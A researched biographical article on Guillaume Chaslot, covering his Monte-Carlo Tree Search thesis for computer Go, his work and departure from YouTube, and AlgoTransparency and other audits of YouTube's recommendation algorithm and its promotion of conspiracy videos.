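# Guillaume Chaslot: from computer Go research to critic of YouTube's recommendations

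## Who Chaslot is, and his doctoral research on computer Go

Guillaume Chaslot, born in Saint-Étienne in 1981, is a French computer scientist. He wrote his doctorate on programs that play the board game Go, worked at Google and YouTube, and later became a public critic of YouTube's recommendations. He is best known for founding AlgoTransparency, a project to show which videos YouTube recommends, and for appearing in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020). EU DisinfoLab wrote in *The many faces fighting disinformation* that he had achieved media recognition "as a whistle blower of sorts".

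Chaslot's doctoral thesis, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), ends with a curriculum vitae that covers his career up to that year. AlgoTransparency's *Who we are* and a short profile by the French search engine Qwant, *Guillaume Chaslot* (2021), name his later employers but give no dates.

- 1999 to 2002: preparatory classes at the Lycée du Parc in Lyon, the usual route into France's engineering schools.
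- 2002 to 2005: École Centrale de Lille, with an internship on computer Go at Paris Descartes University and a second master's degree, in artificial intelligence and data mining.
- August 2005: start of the doctorate at Maastricht University in the Netherlands.
- September 2008: visiting researcher at the computer science laboratory of Paris-Sud 11 University.
- 30 September 2010: defence of the thesis. Gerhard Weiss supervised it, with Mark Winands, Bruno Bouzy and Jos Uiterwijk as co-supervisors.
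- After the doctorate: Microsoft and Google, including YouTube. His later roles include AlgoTransparency, a Mozilla fellowship and an advisory post at the Center for Humane Technology.

YouTube's suggestions come from a recommender system, software that chooses which items, such as videos, to show a user next. Its engineers choose an objective function, the quantity they want the algorithm to maximise. For a video site, that could be the number of clicks or the total time people spend watching. Two systems with the same videos and users will recommend different things if they maximise different quantities. Game programs also have objective functions, but these are easier to state. When Chaslot tuned his Go program, the objective was the share of games it won.

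### Why Go resisted the methods that worked for chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. A player who surrounds enemy stones removes them, and whoever holds more territory at the end wins. Chaslot wrote in his preface that the contrast between these simple rules and the difficulty of building a strong program drew him to the problem.

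Chess programs had long combined a search with an evaluation function. The search explores a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. The standard algorithm, alpha-beta search, skips branches that cannot affect the outcome. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the position with the evaluation function, a formula based on features such as the pieces left on the board.

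Both halves of this design fail in Go. Chaslot noted that a player has about 250 legal moves on average, compared with 35 in chess. Searching every line of play four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million lines in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. The evaluation function was the worse problem, because nobody had a good one. The value of a group of stones depends on whether it can avoid capture, and finding that out may take a long search. Territory depends on whether the groups around it survive, and influence, the prospect of making territory later, is even vaguer.

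The best Go programs of 2005 combined alpha-beta search, expert rules and stored patterns, and people who knew their weaknesses could beat them easily. In 1997 the program HandTalk beat a trainee professional with a handicap of 11 stones, meaning that HandTalk started with 11 stones on the board. A year later an amateur, Jean-Loup Gailly, gave HandTalk 20 stones and still won.

In 1993, Bernd Brügmann had suggested a way to judge a position without a formula: the computer finishes the game many times with random moves and averages the results of these simulated games, called playouts. Quadrupling the number of playouts only halves the random error in the average. Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter made the idea competitive after 2000, though it fitted badly into an alpha-beta search. Chaslot calculated how long such a search would take in chess, where a typical program evaluates a million positions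 in about a second. At 10,000 playouts per position and 100,000 playouts per second, the same million positions would take 28 hours.

### How Monte-Carlo Tree Search works

Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) avoids that cost by spending its playouts unevenly. It keeps a tree of positions in memory, with a visit count and an average result for each, and uses the results so far to decide where the next playout should start. Winands, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a reference article with the same title as the thesis, defines it as a best-first search that needs no positional evaluation function. The program repeats four steps until its thinking time runs out:

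1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the stored tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, usually one per playout.
3. Playout. It plays the game to the end from there, with random or lightly guided moves.
4. Backpropagation. It carries the result back up the path and updates the count and average of every position on the way.

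It then plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a move with few visits may owe its average to luck. In Mango, the program Chaslot wrote at Maastricht, the choice made no measurable difference with enough playouts, but picking the highest average was clearly weaker with less than about a second of search time. Programs pass averages up the tree for the same reason. Passing up the value of the best reply, as a chess program would, favours whichever reply had lucky playouts.

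Selection carries most of the difficulty. A program that always follows the best average may never return to a good move that began with a few unlucky playouts, and one that spreads its effort evenly wastes most of it. The usual answer is UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which chooses the move with the highest value of

value + C · √(ln N / n)

Here "value" is the average result of the playouts that went through the move, n is the number of times the program has visited that move, N is the number of visits to the position before the move, and ln is the natural logarithm. C is a constant the programmer sets by experiment. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly while the program tries other moves.

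Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times, and the three possible moves have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after 60, 30 and 10 visits. With C = 1, their scores are 0.877, 0.892 and 1.079, so the program tries the third move, which has the lowest value but the fewest visits. If ten more visits leave that move's value at 0.4, its score drops to 0.885, and the program next tries the second move, which now scores 0.896. With C = 0.2, the scores after the first 100 visits are 0.655, 0.578 and 0.536, so the program chooses the first move.

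Most of the credit for MCTS belongs to researchers other than Chaslot. Rémi Coulom published a version in 2006, and his program Crazy Stone won that year's Computer Olympiad on the small 9×9 board. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT the same year, building on earlier work on slot-machine problems, in which a gambler must learn which of several machines pays best. Chaslot counts a third variant from 2006, Objective Monte-Carlo, which he published with colleagues. It gave each move playouts in proportion to its estimated chance of being better than the current favourite. *Research Summary*, a short text by Baier, another Maastricht researcher, cites only Coulom and Kocsis and Szepesvári for the method. Mango itself later switched to UCT, which supports that shorter list.

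### What the thesis added

Chaslot's own contribution was to make the method play better, and nearly all of it first appeared in co-authored papers. His thesis starts from the problem that plain MCTS coped with the 9×9 board but failed on larger ones, where there are too many moves to try each often enough. To address this, Chaslot worked with Winands, Uiterwijk, Bouzy and Jaap van den Herik to develop two "progressive strategies", which use Go knowledge to guide the search early on and reduce its influence as playouts accumulate.

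The first, progressive bias, adds a term H/(n + 1) to the UCT score, where H is a score based on what the move captures or saves, how well it fits known patterns and how close it is to recent moves. The 89,119 patterns came from 2,000 professional games. In Mango, this term dominated up to about 100 visits and mattered little beyond 500. Computing H took around a thousand times as long as playing one move in a playout, so Mango computed it only for positions with at least 30 visits, which reduced its speed by 4%.

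The second strategy, progressive widening, initially excludes most moves from the search. Mango started with the five moves that had the highest H and added more as playouts accumulated, reaching the tenth after about 186 playouts and the twentieth after about 2,560. Coulom independently invented the same technique and gave it the name progressive widening.

Chaslot tested both against GNU Go, a free program that does not use MCTS, with 20,000 playouts per move for Mango.

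| Board | GNU Go's level | Plain Mango won | Mango with both strategies won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 10 | 33.2% of 1,000 games | 61.7% of 2,000 games |
| 13×13 | 10 | 8.5% of 500 games | 35.1% of 500 games |
| 19×19 | 0 | 0% of 200 games | 48.2% of 500 games |

GNU Go ran at its lowest level on the full board, so Mango's results there can't be compared directly with those on 13×13. The relevant comparison is within each row. The improved Mango also beat the unimproved version in 88% of 200 games on 9×9, 81% of 500 on 13×13 and all 300 on 19×19. The techniques worked in other programs too. Progressive widening raised Crazy Stone's win rate against GNU Go on the full board from zero to 37.5%. After Winands and a colleague added progressive bias to a program for Lines of Action, another board game, it beat its earlier version in 74.2% of 20,000 games.

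Improving the playouts proved harder than improving selection. In 2006 Bouzy and Chaslot trained the playout moves of Bouzy's program Indigo on the results of simulated games. The trained moves beat the old ones head to head, yet Indigo played worse with them. Training had made the playouts too predictable, and such similar games gave the search little information. The fault lay in the objective function, which rewarded winning playouts rather than informing the search. They then trained the moves on quick estimates of how much better one move was than another, with as few as 20 playouts per move. Compared with using patterns written by an expert, Indigo now scored 3 points more per game on 9×9 but 30 points fewer on 19×19, which Chaslot attributed to training only on the small board. Coulom later refined the approach, using professional games as the standard for a good move.

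Another chapter covered Mango's settings, including the constant C in the UCT rule. Chaslot and three colleagues tuned eleven of them at once using the cross-entropy method, which draws many random combinations, keeps the best and draws the next batch close to them. Each round tried 100 combinations on the 9×9 board and kept ten. The best results took 500 games per combination and three days on ten four-core computers. Mango's win rate against GNU Go rose from 61.8% to 65.0%, over 10,000 games with each version, and C fell from 0.7 to 0.43. The gain was small for that much computing, although the programmers had already tuned the old settings carefully by hand. The new settings also won 66.3% of 10,000 games against the old ones on the 19×19 board, where they had not been tuned, so the improvement was not limited to playing GNU Go on 9×9.

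Chaslot also worked on how to divide one search among several processor cores. Tristan Cazenave and Nicolas Jouandeau had proposed leaf parallelisation, in which all cores play separate playouts from the same new position, and root parallelisation, in which each core grows its own tree and the program adds up the results at the end. Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik put forward tree parallelisation, in which all cores work on one shared tree, with locks to stop them from overwriting each other's data. At Coulom's suggestion, each core also recorded a temporary loss at every position it entered, which sent the other cores elsewhere unless the position was clearly the best.

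They compared the schemes on 13×13 against GNU Go, with one second per move, and measured how many times as long a single core would have needed to play as well. With 16 cores, the figure was 14.9 for root parallelisation, the simplest scheme, 8.5 for their own shared tree and 2.4 for leaf parallelisation. With four cores, root parallelisation reached 6.5, a bigger gain than four times the computing power would explain. Chaslot suspected that a single search can stay on an inferior move for a long time, and that several independent searches are less likely to do so together. If that is right, the result partly reflects a badly balanced selection rule, and he expected the shared tree to catch up once someone fixed it. In a smaller test on 9×9 with four cores, root parallelisation and the shared tree already performed equally well.

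The last technical chapter used MCTS to build an opening book, a stored set of replies for the first moves of a game. The method used whole games played by MoGo, a strong French program, in place of random playouts. Olivier Teytaud and Arpad Rimmel devised a version that nearly always followed the move with the best record. With a book of 3,000 such games, MoGo won 69.6% of its games against MoGo without a book, at six hours a side. With a book by the Go champion Pierre Audouard, it won 56.3%. However, the automatic book settled early on the centre point as the first move and hardly examined anything else, which human opponents could exploit. Chaslot and his colleagues therefore added a second version that explored more widely by picking each move according to its chance of being the best. On a public server for Go programs, the two books raised MoGo's rating from 2216 to 2256 and 2268, but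 each played only about 375 games, too few to show which was better. Merging the books gave a rating of only 2237.

### Mango, MoGo and what came after

The Go program Mango was the test bed for most of this work. Chessprogramming wiki's *Guillaume Chaslot* names Jahn-Takeshi Saito, a colleague at Maastricht, as Mango's co-author. Mango entered ten international computer tournaments in 2006 and 2007 and finished in the top half of each. Its best results in 2007 were second places on the 13×13 board in January and May.

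MoGo was the stronger program. It began as a master's project by Yizao Wang under Rémi Munos. Sylvain Gelly and Teytaud joined a few months later, and Chaslot joined at the beginning of 2008. By then MoGo had won the 2007 Computer Olympiad and beaten a professional, Guo Juan, in an even game on 9×9. Its full-board milestones came while Chaslot was on the team. In 2008 MoGo became the first program to beat a professional in an official match with a nine-stone handicap. Crazy Stone won with eight and seven stones the same year. In 2009 MoGo won with seven stones against a player of the top professional rank and with six against one of the lowest. Chaslot still wrote in 2010 that no program had come close to the best humans on the full board.

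That changed in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation, by four games to one without a handicap. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that suggested moves and scored positions, giving it the evaluation function that Go programs had always lacked. Its successor AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts in 2017, and AlphaZero and MuZero then applied the same kind of search to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Atari video games.

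## His work at Google and YouTube, and how he came to leave

Chaslot went into industry after Maastricht, and accounts of his next three years agree more on his employers than on the dates. AlgoTransparency lists Microsoft first and Google second. According to KQED, the public broadcaster in San Francisco, he worked on YouTube's recommendations from 2010. MIT Technology Review reports that he was at YouTube in 2011 and then at its parent company, Google, until 2013, and that he also worked on display advertising there. He spent three years at Google, according to *Fake news is part of a bigger problem* (2018), a Columbia Journalism Review article that draws on an interview with him.

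If Chaslot spent three years at Google and left in 2013, he started in 2010, which supports KQED's account. He defended his thesis on 30 September 2010, which leaves little time for a job at Microsoft before Google. Either that job was very short or he took it before the defence. An unsigned article, *An enigmatic algorithm* (2019), dates his work on YouTube's recommendations to 2010–11, which fits both KQED and MIT Technology Review. If those dates are right, he spent at most two years on the recommender system, and possibly much less.

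Later descriptions of Chaslot's work in this period tend to be generous. *Down the Rabbit Hole by Design* (2019), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, which he advises, says he "helped write YouTube's recommendation engine". Chaslot himself wrote in 2017 of "the powerful algorithm I helped build". MIT Technology Review says more cautiously that he "spent some time working on recommendations". "Helped" is fair, but he was neither the system's originator nor one of its long-term builders. YouTube began building it in 2008, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a company blog post by Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade on the system. Engineers kept rebuilding it long after Chaslot left.

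### From clicks to watch time

While Chaslot was at Google, YouTube changed what its recommendations were optimised for. In a March 2012 post, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, YouTube explained that the lists beside the player and on the homepage ranked videos by clicks. It compared this to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped past it. A misleading title or preview image could attract a click from someone who left seconds later. From the following week, time watched would be the leading indicator, though clicks would still count.

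Suppose 100 people open one video and leave after ten seconds, while 50 people open another and watch for ten minutes. A system that counts clicks ranks the first video higher because it has twice as many, but one that counts watch time ranks the second far higher because it has 500 minutes against about 17.

Business Insider dates the switch to 15 March 2012. Views fell by 20% at once, according to Goodrow, but people watched for longer. Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reported that average watch time had reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. In October YouTube extended the change to its search results, where, as Tubefilter (2012) explained, hits and likes had been the main factors.

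YouTube publicly explained its focus on watch time in a post. People watched more than 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, it wrote, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the site had "a lot of growing to do". YouTube wrote that it favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Creators who shortened their videos so that more people would finish them, or who padded them out, had therefore misunderstood the rule.

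These dates seem to conflict with Chaslot's own account. In an interview published in Lorica (2018), *The importance of transparency and user control in machine learning*, Chaslot said of his time on the algorithm that "our goal was to optimize watch time". If he stopped working on YouTube in 2011, he did so before watch time governed the recommendations the public saw. The dates and his statement can both still be true, since YouTube's March 2012 post mentions earlier experiments and Goodrow writes that the company learned in 2011 that clicks were a poor guide. Chaslot would then have worked on the new target while YouTube was developing it and seen its effects mainly in tests.

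### Why he thought watch time favours conspiracy videos

Chaslot argues that YouTube's algorithm can spread conspiracy theories without anyone at the company wanting it to, and without the software recognising them. His example in the Lorica interview is a video claiming that the media is lying. A viewer who believes it stops going to other media and spends more time on YouTube, so an algorithm built to maximise time on the site will recommend the video to more people. The argument depends on the broad target that YouTube described in 2012. A system that counted only the minutes spent on each video would not have rewarded a video for turning people away from other media.

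In The Daily Beast's *How YouTube Pulled These Men Down a Vortex of Far Right Hate*, Chaslot says that recommending videos against the flat-earth theory to its followers was "bad for watch-time", so YouTube's system would not do it. He wrote in 2017 that once the algorithm favours a conspiracy video, other people have a reason to upload similar ones. Those uploads keep viewers watching, so the algorithm recommends the theory more, and the number of videos makes the theory look more credible.

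He also said that when the algorithm recommended violent videos, his colleagues blamed violent users and called the system a mirror of society. Chaslot argued that this mirror distorts, enlarging some parts of life and hiding others.

Goodrow disputes the central claim. He writes that YouTube has seen no evidence that borderline content (its name for videos that come close to breaking its rules) is on average more engaging than other videos. People upload more videos claiming that the Earth is flat than that it is round, but the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

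That last result is the strongest evidence, because YouTube changed something and measured what followed, although tabloid content is not the same as conspiracy theories. The averages are weaker evidence, because Chaslot's argument concerns the people whom a video convinces, who may be few and still watch a great deal. The recommender also chooses videos for each person separately. By 2021 YouTube had been demoting borderline content for two years, which would have reduced its views. Goodrow does not publish the data behind his figures, but Chaslot's case in these interviews rests on reasoning and recollection rather than internal measurements.

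In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that borderline content was more engaging on Facebook, which supports Chaslot's view. According to TNW's *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019), Google would not tell the site whether the same was true of YouTube, though its spokesperson told a conference that people engaged more with quality content. Chaslot said his own experience inclined him to believe Zuckerberg.

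### The prototype and the dispute over his departure

Chaslot says that he tried to change things from inside. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2011 he built a prototype that used a person's Google search results and search history. Someone who searched for "Ford Focus" would first see results about that car, then results about cars in general, and then results on other subjects the person had searched for, such as ice skating. Chaslot cited the prototype as proof that it is easy to build tools that take people outside their filter bubbles, the narrow range of material that a personalised service keeps showing them.

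He also worked on the recommendations themselves. *An enigmatic algorithm* reports that he told NBC News about a project to make them more diverse, which the company shut down because it did worse on watch time. If that is right, YouTube used watch time to judge proposed changes as well as to rank videos, and would have rejected a tool that reduced viewing time even if it succeeded in giving people a wider choice.

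The accounts of how his job ended differ.

| Account | How it ended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| KQED | Google fired him | He pursued a project against filter bubbles after his manager advised him not to |
| MIT Technology Review | Google fired him | He tried to give users more control over recommendations |
| CJR | Google let him go | Underperformance, after he spent too much of his "20-percent time" on such projects |
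| *An enigmatic algorithm* | Google fired him in 2013 | He asked too many questions about how the company managed the algorithm |
| EU DisinfoLab | He left | He could not persuade colleagues to act, or even to recognise the problem |

All of these appear to be based on Chaslot's own account. When MIT Technology Review asked for comment, neither Google nor YouTube addressed his claim about the firing. EU DisinfoLab's "left" may just be loose wording, since someone who is fired also leaves.

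CJR's version is the most convincing, partly because it is the least favorable to him. "20-percent time" is the share of working hours that Google employees may spend on their own projects. An engineer who put too much effort into such projects could well have fallen short on his assigned work, and his manager could have warned him about it. Google may then have dismissed him only for neglecting his job, or it may also have objected to what he was trying to build. Chaslot's recollections aren't enough to determine which.

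The timing is also less clear than KQED suggests. KQED reports that Google fired him "shortly after" he ignored his manager's advice, but MIT Technology Review dates the prototype to 2011 and his departure from Google to 2013. He may have kept developing such tools after he moved from YouTube to Google, or KQED's account may compress two years of events.

### How far his inside knowledge reaches

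Chaslot is a useful witness to how YouTube's engineers set their priorities around 2011. "Total watch time was what we went for", he told CJR, adding that his proposals for recommending better-quality videos were rejected. YouTube's own posts from 2012 confirm the focus on watch time, but Chaslot is the only source for the rejections. Goodrow's one counterexample is that YouTube was already using software in 2011 to identify racy or violent videos and keep them out of recommendations.

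His experience is a much weaker guide to the system in use when he began criticising it publicly. YouTube told MIT Technology Review that its recommendations had "changed substantially" and no longer worked as they had five years earlier, when he was an employee. According to Scientific American, Google's AI division, Google Brain, took over the recommendations in 2015. YouTube's engineers publicly described the resulting deep-learning system in 2016, three years after Chaslot left. Such a system finds patterns in viewing data that no engineer has specified, so even a detailed memory of the older code would not reveal how the new system behaves.

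YouTube also says it now aims for satisfaction as well as time. Goodrow describes surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers and checks the predictions against real responses held out of the training. Likes, dislikes and shares count too. A YouTube help page now lists the algorithm's two goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction.

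Chaslot had called for something similar. He told Lorica in April 2018 that extreme videos would do less well if YouTube maximised likes and dislikes, or asked people whether a video had helped them in their lives. He added that the company wasn't failing at such alternatives, since "they don't even try". YouTube's statement to MIT Technology Review contradicts that remark.

Satisfaction may also be a weaker remedy than he hoped. Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. When YouTube changed its algorithm in 2017 to favour more gratifying videos, its executives acknowledged that this could help hoaxes spread, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, which cites Reuters. YouTube has since added a separate check on quality. Human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and potential harm, a model learns to copy their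 judgements, and YouTube demotes videos the model classes as borderline. Goodrow reports that after this began in 2019, American viewers spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to.

Chaslot accepted that some of these changes were real. He told CJR in 2018 that YouTube's search had begun to favour better videos, though the recommendations remained "very divisive politically". When the company announced a year later that it would stop recommending conspiracy videos, he called the decision "a great victory which will save thousands", according to Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube’s Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019).

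Chaslot's better reply to the charge that he was out of date was that people didn't need to know YouTube's code to see what it recommends. Google told TNW that it could not reproduce his findings and that his method did not reflect how recommendations work. Chaslot answered that he would love to know of any discrepancies, and that Google could show them by publishing which videos YouTube recommends. Google released no further information.

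### Between Google and the public campaign

Before becoming a campaigner, Chaslot did some work for smaller technology companies, KQED reports. Using Data's *But there are so many of them* recounts a long bus ride through France in 2014, on which the man beside him watched one video after another about a secret government plan to kill a quarter of the population. Each video started automatically when the last one ended. Chaslot tried to explain that the plot was untrue and that YouTube was showing the man more of what it predicted he wanted.

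In that account, he discovered during the bus ride how severe the problem was. KQED and EU DisinfoLab say he discovered it while working at the company, where he had already noticed the flat-earth videos. He may have known about the pattern at YouTube and understood only later what it could do to a viewer. His memory of what he saw and argued at YouTube may also include some of what he learned afterwards.

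He began tracking recommendations in 2016, while he still had other work. *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017), an April blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, gave his employer as Bayes Impact, a non-governmental organisation that writes open-source software for the public good. By May 2018 he had founded a consulting firm, IntuitiveAI, and the non-profit AlgoTransparency, according to his speaker biography for a data conference in London.

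## AlgoTransparency: how he measured YouTube's recommendations, and what other studies found

Chaslot built AlgoTransparency around a program he wrote in 2016. The program performs an algorithm audit, studying YouTube's recommender system from outside by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs.

On its website, AlgoTransparency claims that YouTube's pursuit of watch time has amplified disinformation and helped to "polarize the public debate". To show amplification, a researcher has to compare the recommendations with what people would otherwise have seen, and to show polarisation, find out whether people's opinions changed. Chaslot's program records only what YouTube recommends, so most of the evidence on these claims comes from other people's studies.

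### How the audit program works

Whoever runs the program chooses a search term and three numbers: how many search results to start from, how many recommendations to follow from each video, and how many levels deep to go. The program then does the following:

1. It searches YouTube for the term and takes the top results as seed videos.
2. It opens each seed video and records the first few videos listed "up next".
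3. It opens those videos in turn and records what YouTube recommends beside them.
4. It repeats this down to the chosen depth, then ranks the videos it has found.

Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues describe the program in detail in *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition* because they used a modified version of it. They set all three numbers to five. Five search results then lead to 25 recommendations, and the next levels add 125, 625 and 3,125, for a total of 3,905 videos from one search. The number of different videos is smaller because many of the lists overlap. If a video appears on many branches, a viewer starting from that search could easily come across it.

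Unlike the tree search in Chaslot's Go programs, the audit program follows every branch to the same depth, whether or not real viewers would follow it.

AlgoTransparency also runs without a viewing history, so it records only YouTube's default recommendations, not personalised ones. This keeps one person's habits out of the results, but most YouTube users have a history. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, raised this objection to such audits in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022). She said they can describe the default settings, but "that's not actually how people are encountering recommendations".

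Chaslot published early results in a 2017 post on the blogging site Medium, *How YouTube's A.I. Boosts Alternative Facts*. He compared YouTube's search results with the videos his program reached by following recommendations. When he searched whether the Earth is flat or round, flat-earth videos made up a larger share of the recommendations than of the search results. He reported the same pattern for videos calling global warming a hoax. The comparison is useful because both lists draw on the same library of videos, but it isn't neutral. If one flat-earth video ranks high in the search, a system that recommends similar videos will offer more of them, and the program will then follow the recommendations from those videos.

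### The 2016 election study

Before the November 2016 US presidential election, Chaslot ran the program on searches for "Trump" and "Clinton". A few weeks after the vote, he wrote that more than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Trump, whichever name the program had searched for.

He later gave his database of 8,052 videos to the Guardian, which published its own analysis in February 2018. Its reporters classified the 1,000 most recommended videos by hand. They judged 643 to be clearly partisan, of which 551 (86%) favoured Trump and 92 (14%) favoured Clinton. The other 357 were neutral, unrelated to the election or too hard to classify.

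Many of the videos had disappeared from YouTube by then. The Guardian first counted only those its reporters could watch, and 84% of the partisan ones favoured Trump. It then added missing videos if the title made the slant obvious or if reporters could find a copy, which gave the 86% figure. A title is weaker evidence than a video, but the two percentages are so close that the missing videos can't explain the result.

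YouTube rejected the analysis, telling the Guardian that the sample did not accurately represent what the site had recommended before the election. It also said its systems reflect what people search for, which videos exist and what people choose to watch, so a lean towards Trump showed viewers' interest, not bias towards a candidate.

Chaslot's data cannot settle that objection, because they contain no baseline. If 86% of the partisan election videos people were watching at the time favoured Trump, a recommender system that simply followed demand would have produced the Guardian's figure. If the share was 50%, the system was boosting Trump's side, and if it was 95%, the system was holding it back. Using the videos available as the baseline, instead of those watched, might give a different answer.

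YouTube's defence has a weakness of its own. The company said that recommendations drove about 70% of the time people spent watching in 2018. The system therefore partly shaped what people watched, so even full viewing figures would not have been an independent measure of interest.

### YouTube's 2019 change and Chaslot's test of it

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content and content that could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such videos would stay on the site. Chaslot welcomed the decision as a great victory, then helped to check whether YouTube carried it out.

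Chaslot worked with Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, on *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), which used a fixed set of channels instead of search terms. They started from 250 of the most popular English-language channels, followed recommendations until they had 12,000, and kept 1,146 that dealt with news and information. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program opened the latest video from each channel and recorded the first 20 recommendations. They analysed the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most each day, more than 8 million recommendations in total.

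There were too many videos to watch, so they trained software on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others to estimate how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory. It used the video's transcript, title, description, tags and up to 200 comments, which it scored for their wording and for qualities such as toxicity. On 340 new videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, 78% of those it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones. To allow for false alarms, they counted a video with a 70% likelihood as 0.7 of a conspiracy video and ignored any video below 50%.

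Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of the recommendations in late 2018. The share began falling steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June. YouTube said that month that people were spending 50% less time on such videos through recommendations, and in December it raised the figure to 70%, which Goodrow also gives. Faddoul and colleagues found these statements mostly consistent with their data, although they had counted recommendations and YouTube had measured viewing time.

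The improvement did not fully last. Because a recommendation beside a popular video reaches more people, the researchers also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared next to. The weighted share had peaked at about 6%. It rose again after May 2019, and by the end of the study it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change. The researchers suggested that video makers might have learned to avoid detection, or that YouTube might have replaced manual checks with automatic ones or relaxed its criteria.

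The results for individual channels are the best evidence that YouTube acted deliberately. Ten channels accounted for more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. This second shift is harder to interpret, since comments carried 64% of the weight in the software's final score and the software may have flagged some ordinary videos because of the audience they attracted.

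YouTube's effort was also selective. The researchers found few recommendations for videos on the three subjects it had named in January, and none for videos promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. But they found many for videos about aliens and lost civilisations, religious prophecies and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in American government. They concluded that YouTube could detect such material well, and that it decided what to demote as a matter of policy.

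This is Chaslot's most careful work on the subject. Although he was a campaigner who had criticised the company, the paper confirmed much of what it said. The researchers also answered Google's complaint that it could not reproduce his findings by publishing their channel list, training videos and the videos they had flagged. However, the paper covers only default recommendations. *Systematic review* (2022), a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, describes a study by Hussein and colleagues that added viewing histories. Accounts that had watched conspiracy videos received recommendations for more of them.

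### Other audits without a viewing history

Alfano and colleagues tested whether harmless interests can lead to conspiracy theories. After registering their prediction, they ran their version of Chaslot's program in August and September 2019 on six topics, with five search terms for each. Three people rated each of the 100 most recommended videos per topic. A video counted as mildly conspiratorial if it claimed that powerful forces were influencing its subject, and as severely conspiratorial if it also claimed that those forces were hiding the evidence.

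The share of still-available videos that were conspiratorial was 47.5% for "gurus" (commentators such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro), 11.5% for natural foods, 9.6% for firearms, 7.2% for fitness, 3.4% for martial arts and 3.0% for tiny houses. The researchers had correctly predicted which topics would rank highest and lowest. The figure for gurus is high partly because the definition of "conspiratorial" was broad enough to cover claims that powerful people are influencing events, which political commentators often make.

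The study supports Chaslot's claim that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos to people who had not asked for them, and shows that this continued after January 2019. Alfano and colleagues write that they had no neutral baseline, so they could not say whether YouTube amplified such videos, that is, recommended them more than an alternative system would. They also did not establish that anyone follows these paths of recommendations.

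A much larger audit from France has the same gap. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, sent automated browsers to YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each browser started without a history, picked a news video at random, played it for about five minutes and let autoplay choose four more. Over 12,000 sessions, the browsers collected 1.31 million recommendations. Recommendations for newspapers' videos fell from 24,000 at the first step to 8,000 at the fifth, while those for YouTube's own creators, including politicians, rose from 51,000 to 65,000.

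Among politicians' channels, the far left received 444,116 recommendations and the far right 150,927. The centre, moderate left and moderate right together received 1,415. These totals are inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Politicians' channels belong to the group of YouTube creators, which received at most about 325,000 recommendations over the five steps. The paper's statistical models use 88,000 for the far left and 15,000 for the far right. On either set of numbers, the far left and far right received far more recommendations than the other politicians' channels, but how many more is uncertain.

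The imbalance appeared at the first step and grew only slightly as the browsers watched more, so the audit found little sign of viewers being drawn steadily towards the extremes. Figeac and colleagues also could not tell how much the pattern reflected the videos available on YouTube. Their labelled sources included only five channels from the moderate left and two from the centre. Parties in these groups may have made little use of YouTube, or YouTube may have rarely recommended them.

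### Studies with real users and realistic histories

Other researchers have asked whether the system leads people to more extreme videos than they would choose themselves. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues had 100,000 automated users each watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum to build a viewing history, then follow the "up next" list for 20 steps. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of like-minded videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing users and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing.

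Those shifts are tiny. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic accounted for at most 2.5% of recommendations. But more than 32% of the automated users, and up to 40% of the most right-wing ones, came across at least one such recommendation. A small share of recommendations can still reach many people, which gives some support to Chaslot's concern about scale.

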